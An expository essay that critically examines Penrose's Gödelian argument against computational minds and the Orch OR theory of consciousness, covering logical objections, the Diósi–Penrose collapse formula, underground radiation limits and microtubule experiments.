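Mathematicians sometimes make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one found the error in it for eleven years. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns the ideal that mathematicians strive for. He asks how they could even approach a non-computable ideal if they were computers themselves.

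A very simple program can end up with the right answer about whether any other program runs forever, if it is allowed to change its answer. It first answers yes, then runs the other program and changes its answer to no if that program halts, however long that takes. No program could be right in every case if it had to be right the first time. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the program that changes its answer, because some of its answers are wrong for a while, so it isn't sound.

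The program can never determine which of its answers are final, so Penrose could object that it is only guessing, whereas a proof gives certainty. But Kempe's readers couldn't tell which of their answers were final either, and the example is enough to answer Penrose's question about how a computer could approach the ideal.

Penrose also argues in *Shadows of the Mind* that the errors that matter form a finite set, so only a kind of conspiracy could stop every computational procedure from removing them. A program that removes them does exist, because a program can contain any finite list of corrections. But the corrected system would be *knowably* sound only if someone knew which list was right.

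In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman gives a counterexample to Penrose's claim in the book that a consistent system stays consistent if its Gödel statement is added as an axiom. Feferman's system, F, consists of PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". F is consistent, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the extra axiom. But F's Gödel statement, G(F), implies that F is consistent, and therefore that PA is too, since PA is part of F. Adding G(F) to F produces a contradiction, even though G(F) is true. A mathematician who reasoned according to F would become inconsistent by doing what Penrose recommends. Feferman didn't think that correcting technical slips like this one would affect Penrose's overall case, but the example does show that the argument requires the mathematician's methods to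 meet a stricter standard than consistency, and the mathematician to know that they do.

### Knowing one's own program

The third premise makes two claims. One is that mathematicians could recognise F as their own system. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can turn any such program into axioms and rules, but these might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspection whether the rules were valid. Scanning the brain wouldn't help Penrose's argument, because the scan would be an extra input, and there is no contradiction if F with extra input can establish more than F alone.

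Penrose accepted that such an opaque but sound algorithm was logically possible, though he thought it far-fetched. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on advanced set theory, so he doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm that handles it correctly. He thought selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. He may be right about that, but a general capacity for reasoning could be computable, and people could have applied it to set theory much later. The evolutionary argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a non-computable capacity.

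Penrose also imagined engineers who build a mathematical robot through learning and simulated evolution. They would know the procedure they had used, so in principle they could work out the formal system for everything the robot would ever prove. But they might still not know whether that system was consistent.

The other claim is that mathematicians could see that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the standard objection to this claim in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. He pointed out that a person can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and that F can prove this too.

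*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives an example of how hard it can be to know whether a formal system is consistent. Take PA and add the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent if the hypothesis is true and inconsistent if it is false, because a calculation in PA can show that it is false. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore requires solving the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of Penrose might say that an idealised mathematician could solve it in principle, but would then have to say the same about the consistency of every formal system. No program can determine in every case whether a system is consistent, so this defence assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

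Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, he said, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human could ever solve. (Both could be true.) Koellner shows that this either-or statement follows from a precise set of assumptions about an idealised mind. The mind knows all the truths of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. This is a very generous picture of a mathematician, and Koellner chose it to give Penrose every advantage. He then collects results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson on which claims are compatible with it:

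| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some program has the same mathematical output as the mind | Yes |
| The mind knows that some program has the same output as it does | Yes |
| There is a particular program that the mind knows to have the same output as it does | No |

So even this idealised mind could be a computer and know that it was one, as long as it didn't know which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose had a good argument against the last claim in the table and mistook it for an argument against the first.

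Feferman also found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Gödel's theorem was the wrong way to support that view. Mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb rather than by generating every possible proof in turn, and he believed machines couldn't share this kind of understanding. By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing research-level mathematics, and other software had checked some of the proofs line by line. This progress counts against informal claims about what machines can prove, and against Penrose's belief that no computer could keep up a fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation like the one he wrote for an imaginary robot mathematician. It doesn't affect the logical argument, which concerns everything mathematicians could establish in principle.

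### The stronger argument of *Shadows of the Mind*

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which most reviewers overlooked. In the form that Penrose defended in 1996, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof that humans could in principle use. Penrose's shorthand for this is "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
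3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the same supposition, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. G(F′) is therefore true on this supposition, and I can see that it is.
5. F′ should capture everything that I can see on the supposition that I am F, but by Gödel's theorem it does not prove G(F′).
6. I am therefore not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

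Here, mathematicians who suppose "I am F" can conclude that F is sound without inspecting it or discovering whose system it is, as long as they can be certain that human methods of proof are sound.

Chalmers thought this a much better argument than the earlier one, but he concluded that the certainty was the problem. Suppose a reasoner is certain of its own consistency. Write $B(S)$ for "I believe $S$", and use Gödel's method to construct a statement $G$ that is equivalent to "I do not believe $G$":

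$$G\leftrightarrow\neg B(G)$$

If the reasoner believed $G$, it would believe that it believed $G$ and also, because this is what $G$ means, that it did not. It would then be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out and is certain that it is consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe $G$. That conclusion is $G$ itself, so the reasoner now believes $G$ and is inconsistent. This reasoning does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers therefore blamed the contradiction in Penrose's argument on the certainty about soundness, and saw no need to give up the supposition that the mind is a formal system.

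Penrose answered by limiting what the reasoner may assert. He described one that makes assertions only about whether programs run forever, and is always right. It can privately reflect that it is always right without falling into contradiction, because "I do not believe $G$" is not a statement about whether some program runs forever. (This reasoner can't be a computer, since no program is always right about such questions.)

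The restriction avoids Chalmers's contradiction, but it makes the fifth step harder to justify. In that step, the mathematician sees that *if* I am F, then G(F′) is true. The "if" part is about what humans can prove, so the whole statement isn't only about whether a program halts. If F covers only statements about programs, Penrose needs a further reason why F′ should capture this reasoning. If F also covers statements about truth and human knowledge in general, the paradox can return. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* describes a similar dilemma. The argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent, and the usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require further assumptions.

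Later attempts to formalise the argument have also exposed problems with it. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can formalise it in a straightforward way. A more elaborate theory allows Penrose's general strategy to succeed, but only by relying on what the paper calls a "pathological feature". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner used a system that permits statements about truth and provability to refer to themselves without contradiction. Penrose's argument is invalid in that system. Gödel's either-or conclusion still holds there, but neither half can be proved or refuted, so the system also cannot be used to prove that the mind is a machine.

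### From mathematics to physics

If the first step had succeeded, a mathematician's brain would do something that no program could reproduce. Assuming brains obey physical laws, at least one of those laws would then have to be non-computable.

Standard quantum mechanics doesn't provide the non-computable law that Penrose needs. As the physicist David Deutsch noted in 1985, a quantum computer can't compute any function that an ordinary computer can't, because the ordinary computer can simulate it, though slowly. Simulating 300 two-state parts would require tracking about $2\times10^{90}$ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Penrose's argument is about computers with unlimited time and memory, so these practical limits don't affect it. The simulation also can't predict which outcome will occur, but it can pick one at random with the right probabilities,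 and chance would be a poor explanation of mathematical insight.

Electron tunnelling at synapses, entangled phosphorus nuclei and radical pairs all obey standard quantum mechanics. They could all be real and important to how neurons work without providing the non-computable process that Penrose's argument requires.

He therefore wants to change quantum theory itself. He proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of its component states, and that the choice of state is non-computable. Lajos Diósi and others have proposed very similar theories in which the choice is purely random, so an experiment showing that gravity causes collapse would not show that the choice is non-computable. Penrose has given some reasons to expect that it is, but he described them as "admittedly far from conclusive".

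By Penrose's reasoning, being non-computable wouldn't be enough for a physical process to explain human understanding. Alan Turing imagined giving a computer an "oracle", a device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. Such a machine could do things that no program can, but a version of Gödel's theorem still applies to it and to machines with more powerful oracles. Penrose acknowledges that his argument would rule out all of these as models of human understanding, and that this leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". This is a serious difficulty for the step to physics. If physicists wrote down an exact non-computable law, mathematicians might be able to construct a Gödel statement for systems that obey it, and Penrose's reasoning would then imply that human understanding goes beyond that law too.

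The philosopher Tim Maudlin, one of the nine critics, doubted that human behaviour could reveal non-computable physics. Everything a person says or writes is finite, and for any finite record there is a program that would produce it. Penrose replied that astronomers have only a finite number of observations of the planets, but still use them to support one theory over another. Physicists don't observe determinism directly either, but call classical motion deterministic because Newton's equations are deterministic and have passed other tests. In the same way, experiments could confirm a new theory of collapse, and mathematicians could then show that the theory is non-computable. This is a good answer to Maudlin, but it requires a theory to test. Penrose wrote in 1996 that his theory was "yet to be discovered", and nobody has written down a non-computable law of collapse since.

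## Orchestrated objective reduction, the theory of Penrose and Hameroff

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989, he had no plausible site in the neuron for the non-computable collapse he proposed. Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules, which he had spent years modelling as information processors. In the 1990s they set out their joint theory in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*. "Objective reduction" is a collapse that happens by itself, without a measurement, and "orchestrated" refers to the cell processes that prepare the superposition.

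### Why gravity might end a superposition

Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Between measurements, the state follows the Schrödinger equation smoothly and predictably. At a measurement, it jumps at random to one of the alternatives. But measuring devices are made of atoms, so the first rule should also apply to them, and the theory doesn't specify when the second takes over. Decoherence explains why nobody sees interference between a live cat and a dead one, but Penrose objects that it doesn't explain why only one of the two outcomes occurs.

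His own explanation starts from general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime. If a lump of matter is in a superposition of two places, two differently curved spacetimes are in superposition as well. The Schrödinger equation describes change over time, but two different spacetimes have no single time in common. Penrose argues that this makes the energy of the superposition slightly uncertain and the superposition itself unstable, like a radioactive nucleus. Its average lifetime is

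$$\tau\approx\frac{\hbar}{E_G}\qquad\text{with}\qquad E_G=\frac{G}{2}\iint\frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf r)\,\delta\rho(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r'$$

Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, $G$ is the gravitational constant, and $\delta\rho$ is the difference between the two mass densities at each point. For an object in two places at once, $E_G$ is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart against their mutual gravity. More mass means a larger $E_G$ and a faster collapse. A lone electron could stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, whereas a superposition of a 10-kilogram cat in two places would collapse in about $10^{-27}$ seconds.

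Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula in the 1980s by considering how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field, so physicists call it the Diósi–Penrose formula.

### From tubulins to conscious moments

In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe how this collapse would produce consciousness:

1. A tubulin can be in either of two states or in a superposition of both, so it acts as a qubit.
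2. Signals arriving at synapses, together with proteins attached to the microtubules, set the tubulins' states. This is the orchestration.
3. Tubulins in many microtubules become entangled and carry out a quantum computation while the neuron is adding up its inputs.
4. The superposition grows until it has lasted for about $\hbar/E_G$, and then it collapses.
5. The collapse leaves each tubulin in a definite state, which influences whether the neuron fires. The collapse is also a moment of conscious experience.

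Penrose and Hameroff suggest that entanglement spreads between neurons through gap junctions, small channels that connect the insides of some neighbouring cells, but nobody has tested this.

In Orch OR, the collapse of a superposition is a physical event that happens with or without a conscious observer, and consciousness depends on it. Some early quantum physicists thought instead that a conscious observer causes the collapse.

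The theory requires the tubulins to be isolated from their surroundings, for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary quantum computing. If the tubulins become entangled with the surrounding water, the water's mass adds to $E_G$ and makes the collapse happen sooner. The water's state is random, so the outcome is random too, and any non-computable influence on it would be hidden. The tubulins must therefore avoid decoherence for the whole of $\tau$, but Tegmark calculated that they could not.

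### How many tubulins a conscious moment takes

Hameroff and Penrose assume that each atomic nucleus in a tubulin is in two positions about 2.5 femtometres apart, which they also take as the radius of a carbon nucleus. For one carbon nucleus of mass $m$ and radius $a$, the gravitational energy is about

$$E_C\approx\frac{Gm^2}{a}\approx10^{-47}\text{ joules}$$

A single nucleus would take about 300,000 years to collapse. Nuclei that move so little hardly affect each other's contribution to $E_G$, so the contributions add up.

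For a collapse after 500 milliseconds, $E_G$ has to be about $2\times10^{-34}$ joules, which requires about $2\times10^{13}$ carbon nuclei. A tubulin weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so this is about two billion tubulins. The published estimate is one billion, which is close enough for such a rough calculation. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, the period of a 40-hertz brain rhythm associated with consciousness, needs 20 times as much energy and so 20 times as many tubulins.

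A neuron contains about a billion tubulins, and they suppose that perhaps one in a thousand takes part. Scaling from their estimates gives:

| Collapse time | $E_G$ in joules | Tubulins | Neurons, if one tubulin in 1,000 takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | $2\times10^{-34}$ | $10^9$ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | $4\times10^{-33}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ | 20,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ seconds | $10^{-26}$ | $5\times10^{16}$ | 50 billion |

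The energy in the second row is about a trillionth of the thermal energy $kT$ at body temperature. (The 2014 review gives $10^{-29}$ joules, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how such a weak effect could change the state of a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that $E_G$ is an uncertainty in energy that determines how long the superposition lasts, and that ordinary electrical forces change the protein. This is a good reply, since the energy uncertainty of a radioactive nucleus is related to its lifetime in the same way.

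The third row comes from a change Penrose and Hameroff proposed in 2014. Because keeping tubulins coherent for 25 milliseconds is difficult, they suggested that the superpositions last only about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ seconds and that the slower brain rhythms are beats, like the slow throb produced by two musical notes of nearly the same pitch. The frequency of a beat is the difference between the two original frequencies, so quantum states oscillating at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce a beat at 40 hertz.

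However, a faster collapse requires more mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that it takes a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain, but if only one tubulin in a thousand takes part, their formula requires more than half of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A 40-hertz beat also completes only a few millionths of a cycle in $10^{-7}$ seconds, so they have to add a rule that the collapse leaves behind a classical oscillation at the beat frequency. They describe this version of the theory as tentative.

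### From changes of shape to dipoles and spins

In early versions of Orch OR, a tubulin's two states were two shapes of the protein. Changing shape moves thousands of atoms, which takes energy and produces heat. By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose had replaced the shapes with electric dipoles in aromatic rings, which are flat rings of atoms with electrons spread around the ring. Each tubulin has 32 amino acids with such rings. In computer models, the rings line up along spiral paths around the microtubule, and the two directions of the dipoles along a path represent 0 and 1. Many of the rings are in oily pockets that keep water out.

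This saves energy but makes it harder for gravity to cause the collapse. Moving electrons alone contributes almost nothing to $E_G$, because an electron is about 22,000 times lighter than a carbon nucleus. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that when an electron moves a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus shifts by a few femtometres, which would be enough. But the estimate of a billion tubulins holds only if nearly all the nuclei in each protein move by that much. If only the atoms in the rings moved, roughly 200 per tubulin, the theory would need about 40 times as many tubulins.

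In the review, Hameroff and Penrose then favour magnetic dipoles, which are produced by the spins of electrons and perhaps of nuclei and can stay coherent longer than charges. However, they concede that the effect of a spin on the positions of nuclei is "less clear". If reversing a spin moves almost no mass, $E_G$ is close to zero and the superposition doesn't collapse in any useful time. The theory requires states that shift a lot of mass but disturb their surroundings very little, and such states are hard to find.

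### The search for radiation under Gran Sasso

The most direct test of the formula would be to put a heavy object in a superposition and see whether the superposition collapses when predicted. In 2003, Penrose and colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror weighing about a billionth of a gram, whose superposition should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has managed it, because heat and vibration would destroy the superposition first.

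An indirect test has been easier, and it depends on a length, $R_0$, over which each particle's mass is spread. If particles were points, $E_G$ would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. Diósi treats $R_0$ as an unknown constant for experiments to determine. Penrose instead sets it equal to the spread in the position of each nucleus, which leaves nothing to adjust. That spread is about 0.005 nanometres in a cold germanium crystal.

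Diósi also wrote equations for how the collapse happens, in which random collapses constantly nudge every particle, even in objects that aren't in any noticeable superposition. These nudges would make charged particles give off radiation. A smaller $R_0$ means stronger nudges, and the amount of radiation is proportional to $1/R_0^3$.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked for this radiation in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*. They used a germanium detector 8 centimetres across, shielded by lead and copper, in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory under 1,400 metres of rock. In about 62 days it recorded 576 photons with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity. With Penrose's value of $R_0$, their formula predicts about 144,000 additional photons from collapse. Even if collapse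 had caused all 70 extra photons, $R_0$ would be about 0.064 nanometres, more than ten times Penrose's value. They concluded with 95% probability that $R_0$ is larger than 0.054 nanometres.

Two other detectors have since raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, review these results in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026). The strongest limit comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, and puts $R_0$ above 0.45 nanometres.

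These experiments exclude Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's value of $R_0$. They don't exclude Diósi's equations with a larger $R_0$, or versions in which the nudges have too little high-frequency content to produce energetic photons. They also don't test the collapse-time formula on its own. Penrose never supplied equations for the collapse, and Curceanu and colleagues say his argument doesn't predict any radiation.

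The 2021 paper had concluded more broadly that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation" was ruled out. Its reasoning was that the simplest kind of collapse is random, like radioactive decay, and that random collapse with Penrose's lifetime leads to Diósi's equations. Penrose has used that kind of decay himself, so the inference was reasonable. But it relies on an added assumption, and he rejects the picture of collapse behind it. As McQueen (2023) explains in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, Penrose thinks that collapse works retroactively. It makes it true that the particle had been in its new position all along, so the particle doesn't jump there, nothing accelerates it, and it doesn't radiate.

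This answer is consistent with the measurements, but Penrose has no exact mathematics for it. McQueen thinks Penrose can reasonably wait for better concepts, because the theories with exact equations also have serious problems. For now, retroactive collapse explains the missing radiation without making a new prediction that the same kind of detector could check.

### What the limits mean for the number of tubulins

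In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Curceanu, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. A larger $R_0$ blurs each nucleus over a wider region, so a shift of 2.5 femtometres changes the gravitational field much less and the collapse takes longer. To keep the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, the brain would need about $4\times10^{23}$ tubulins in superposition, but it has only about $10^{20}$.

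The researchers also considered separating whole proteins by about 3 nanometres. According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), this would require only $10^{12}$ tubulins, a small fraction of those in the brain. But the separation is much larger than the femtometre separation that Tegmark's critics relied on for slower decoherence. The researchers called Orch OR "highly implausible" under the simplest model of collapse.

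McQueen agrees that they refuted this version but points out that nobody had advocated it. Hameroff and Penrose never adopted Diósi's equations, so the limit on $R_0$ doesn't apply to their theory.

However, Orch OR has a similar problem even without the radiation limit. Its estimate of $2\times10^{10}$ tubulins comes from treating each nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 femtometres. Penrose's rule instead uses the spread in the nucleus's position, which in cold germanium is about 2,000 times larger than that radius. The required number of tubulins grows with the cube of this length. With the germanium value, the 2022 calculation gives about $3\times10^{20}$ tubulins, three times as many as the brain contains. Penrose sometimes defines $E_G$ with an extra factor of $8\pi$, which would reduce the number to about $10^{19}$, still a tenth of the brain's total.

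Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge a large uncertainty about how spread out the nuclei are, and say that it depends on how crystalline microtubules are. But a microtubule at body temperature is unlikely to hold its atoms more tightly than a germanium crystal cooled by liquid nitrogen. This seems to me the most serious of the objections based on the collapse formula, because it uses only Penrose's own assumptions, not Diósi's equations.

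### Objections from biology

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that colchicine, a gout drug, stops microtubules from assembling, yet patients who take it stay conscious. Hameroff and Penrose reply that colchicine doesn't get from the blood into the brain and that microtubules in neurons rarely disassemble. They add that animals become severely impaired when researchers inject colchicine directly into the brain. This answers the objection but doesn't support Orch OR, since neurons also use microtubules to transport supplies, and disrupting that transport would impair the brain whether or not Orch OR is true.

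In 2009, Laura McKemmish and colleagues argued against the idea that tubulins can switch states. The electrons in an aromatic ring spread around the whole ring, so they have no two distinct positions to switch between. Changing the shape of the protein would take energy from GTP, a fuel molecule that tubulin binds, and would produce too much heat. Using up one GTP molecule releases about $8\times10^{-20}$ joules. If a billion tubulins in a neuron each switched ten million times a second, as proposed in the 2014 review, and used one GTP per switch, the neuron would consume roughly 0.8 milliwatts, over three million times its share of the brain's 20 watts.

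Hameroff and Penrose conceded both points. They called their earlier descriptions of shape changes "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading", and said that the theory requires at least two rings, which attract each other through London forces, the weak attractions between fluctuating electron clouds. A second ring makes this attraction possible but doesn't by itself provide two stable states that could store a bit, because two neutral rings can attract each other in their lowest-energy state without either having a lasting dipole. The critics weren't persuaded, and Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2014) called the revised theory "not scientifically justified" in the title of their reply.

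Another dispute is over vibrations in microtubules. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that if a cell keeps supplying energy to a group of molecules, much of the energy could collect in a single shared vibration. Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of this effect. They simulated a microtubule as a single chain of tubulins and found only the weak form, which is classical. Hameroff and Penrose object that a microtubule is a two-dimensional lattice, and cite a simulation of such a lattice in which the vibration patterns matched the places where other proteins attach. The single chain was a simplification, but the lattice simulation doesn't show that microtubules support the strong or coherent form, because a vibration pattern can be entirely classical. Hameroff and Penrose rely more on later laboratory measurements of microtubules.

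Hameroff and Penrose also disagree with other researchers about how tubulins fit together. Each tubulin has two halves, alpha and beta. Hameroff and Penrose favour an arrangement called the A-lattice, in which the alpha half of one tubulin lies beside the beta half of its neighbour, because its regular spirals seem well suited to quantum computing. Studies of mouse brains mostly find the B-lattice, in which like halves lie side by side. Hameroff and Penrose reply that patches of A-lattice might be rare or temporary and still be enough. But if fewer tubulins in each neuron can take part, their theory requires more neurons for a conscious moment.

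### Microtubules outside the brain

Microtubules are found in all complex cells (New Scientist, 2024), so the theory has to explain why neurons are special. Hameroff and Penrose point out that most cells take their microtubules apart when they divide, while neurons don't divide and can keep theirs indefinitely. They add that the microtubules in a neuron's cell body and input branches are short, point in both directions and form networks. These differences could help a cell store information, but nobody has shown that they help it maintain coherence.

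*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) says that Orch OR implies consciousness in a single cell. This is numerically possible, since a cell with a billion tubulins would reach collapse in about half a second if all of them took part, or in about eight minutes if one in a thousand did. Hameroff and Penrose seem willing to accept primitive consciousness in simple organisms. They point out that the single-celled *Paramecium* finds food and mates without any synapses, and they suggest that the first slow conscious moments contributed to the rapid evolution of animals about 540 million years ago.

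The differences within a human brain are harder to explain. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, all with microtubules, but people born without one are conscious. Hameroff proposes that consciousness occurs only in zones where gap junctions synchronise the neurons' input branches, and that these zones move around the brain. This may be right, but then an ordinary electrical property of the network determines which neurons contribute to consciousness, and a theory without quantum collapse could use the same property.

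### From collapse to experience

Hameroff and Penrose criticise conventional neuroscience for not explaining why complex activity in neurons should feel like anything, but their own theory doesn't explain why a collapse should either. They assume that every objective reduction, anywhere in the universe, comes with a tiny element of "proto-conscious" experience, and that orchestration combines these elements into something meaningful. They suggest that proto-consciousness may be a basic feature of the universe, like mass, spin or charge.

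Every theory has to take something as basic, so this isn't a fatal objection. But physicists accept charge as basic because it predicts how particles move, whereas adding experience to a collapse changes nothing an instrument could measure. The formula $\tau\approx\hbar/E_G$ would give the same collapse times even if no collapse produced any experience. It gives only the timing of a conscious moment, and perhaps its intensity if, as Hameroff and Penrose suggest, a larger $E_G$ means a stronger experience. It doesn't explain why one pattern of tubulins would be the sight of red and another a toothache.

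## Experiments on microtubules, anaesthesia and brain scans

Researchers can test Orch OR's predictions about anaesthetics without observing a collapse. According to the theory, anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. Ma and Wang conclude that anaesthetics should therefore weaken quantum signals from microtubules, that more potent drugs should weaken them more, and that drugs which stabilise microtubules should delay anaesthesia. Researchers have reported results of both kinds, and another group believes it has seen signs of entanglement in brain scans. To support a quantum theory of the brain, any of these experiments would have to show that coherence exists, lasts long enough to matter, and changes what neurons do.

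### Energy transfer between tryptophans

Tryptophan is an amino acid with a flat double ring that absorbs ultraviolet light and, within nanoseconds, may give off light of a slightly longer wavelength. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans. An excited tryptophan can also pass its energy to a neighbouring ring without emitting light, because the oscillating charges in one ring make the charges in the other move. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the energy travels this way.

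The team attached a dye to some of the tubulin, which came from pig brains. When energy reaches a dye molecule, the dye absorbs it and the tryptophan's glow ends early. The team varied the amount of dye and timed the glow to estimate how far the energy travelled before the dye absorbed it. At room temperature, it travelled 6.6 nanometres in microtubules and 4.0 nanometres in free tubulin, with each measurement repeated three to five times. A tubulin is about 7 nanometres across, so the energy in microtubules travelled roughly the width of one protein.

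A simulation in which the energy hops at random between rings gave only 1.5 nanometres for microtubules. Ma and Wang take this mismatch as a sign of coherent motion lasting about $10^{-8}$ seconds, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the same interpretation. But Kalra and colleagues didn't measure coherence. Energy can stay in a microtubule for $10^{-8}$ seconds while hopping at random, with no phase relation between rings.

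The paper also suggests a more ordinary explanation for the mismatch. The simulation treated each ring as a tiny dipole, which can underestimate the interaction between rings that nearly touch. Even in free tubulin, the energy travelled more than twice as far as the simulation predicted for a whole microtubule, so much of the mismatch seems to arise within single proteins rather than from the microtubule's lattice. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that the existing results justify measuring coherence in microtubules directly. This is a reasonable request, because the fluorescence results can't replace such a measurement.

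Two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the protein screens the electrical forces between the rings. The effect doesn't seem specific to anaesthetics, because picrotoxin, a drug that causes seizures, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. Ma and Wang say that only computer models have so far shown the predicted match between a drug's potency and its effect on microtubules.

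There is also strong evidence that etomidate acts on a different target, an ion channel that is a receptor for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. In 2003, Rachel Jurd and colleagues reported that mice with one altered amino acid in this receptor were strongly resistant to the drug. Kalra and colleagues make no claim about neural output, and think living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to collect light.

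### Superradiance in microtubules

Superradiance is light emission by many molecules acting together, which makes it faster than emission by one molecule alone. Suppose that $N$ identical molecules lie much closer together than the wavelength of the light they emit, and that they share one excitation:

$$|\psi\rangle=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(|1\rangle+|2\rangle+\dots+|N\rangle\right)$$

Here $|1\rangle$ means that molecule 1 is excited and the others are not, and so on. Any of the molecules could emit the photon, so their amplitudes add. There are $N$ amplitudes, each $1/\sqrt N$ times that of a single excited molecule, so the total is $\sqrt N$ times the single-molecule amplitude. The emission rate is proportional to the square of the total, so the group emits $N$ times as fast as one molecule. If half of the plus signs were minus signs, the amplitudes would cancel and the group would hardly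 glow, which physicists call subradiance. Both effects depend on the phase relation between the molecules, so a clear observation of either would be evidence of coherence.

In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated how strong superradiance could be in microtubules and larger structures. The effect was largest in structures such as the centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps organise cell division. In a perfectly regular centriole with about 100,000 tryptophans, the brightest state would emit roughly 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. When they gave the tryptophans slightly different energies, varying by about as much as the thermal energy, the factor fell to about 20.

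Their experiment was on a smaller scale. They measured the quantum yield, which is the percentage of absorbed photons that a sample emits again, for tryptophan in solution, free tubulin and microtubules. These are their results after correcting for light absorbed by other amino acids and light scattered by the microtubules:

| Sample | Yield with 280-nanometre light | Yield with 295-nanometre light |
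|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

The second column of yields gives the cleaner comparison, because almost nothing except tryptophan absorbs light at 295 nanometres. In that column, the difference between tubulin and microtubules is smaller, and the error ranges nearly touch.

A higher yield is what superradiance predicts, but it has another possible cause. An excited tryptophan can lose its energy as light, at a rate $\Gamma$, or in other ways, mostly as heat, at a rate $\Gamma_{\text{nr}}$. The yield is

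$$\text{QY}=\frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma+\Gamma_{\text{nr}}}$$

The yield would rise from 10.6% to 17.6% if light emission became 1.8 times as fast, or if the other losses fell by 44%, which would not require superradiance. Babcock and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely because tubulin has a lower yield than free tryptophan, which suggests that being inside a protein adds losses. But joining tubulins could reduce some of those losses, for example by restricting the movement of nearby atoms. The microtubule samples also contained taxol, a stabilising drug that was absent from the tubulin samples.

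Measuring how long the glow lasts would help separate the two explanations, since the emission rate is the yield divided by the lifetime. Babcock and colleagues didn't do this, and warn that it would be difficult because the glow doesn't fade at a single steady rate. Superradiance in microtubules is therefore a plausible inference from the yields.

### Why collective emission is not computation

Confirming superradiance in microtubules would not show that they perform quantum computation. A single excitation shared by $N$ tryptophans has $N$ amplitudes, compared with $2^N$ for $N$ qubits, which is why Babcock and colleagues could calculate the states of 100,000 tryptophans on conventional computers. Radio aerials driven in step also strengthen each other's emission without computing anything. The shared excitation ends when the microtubule emits the photon.

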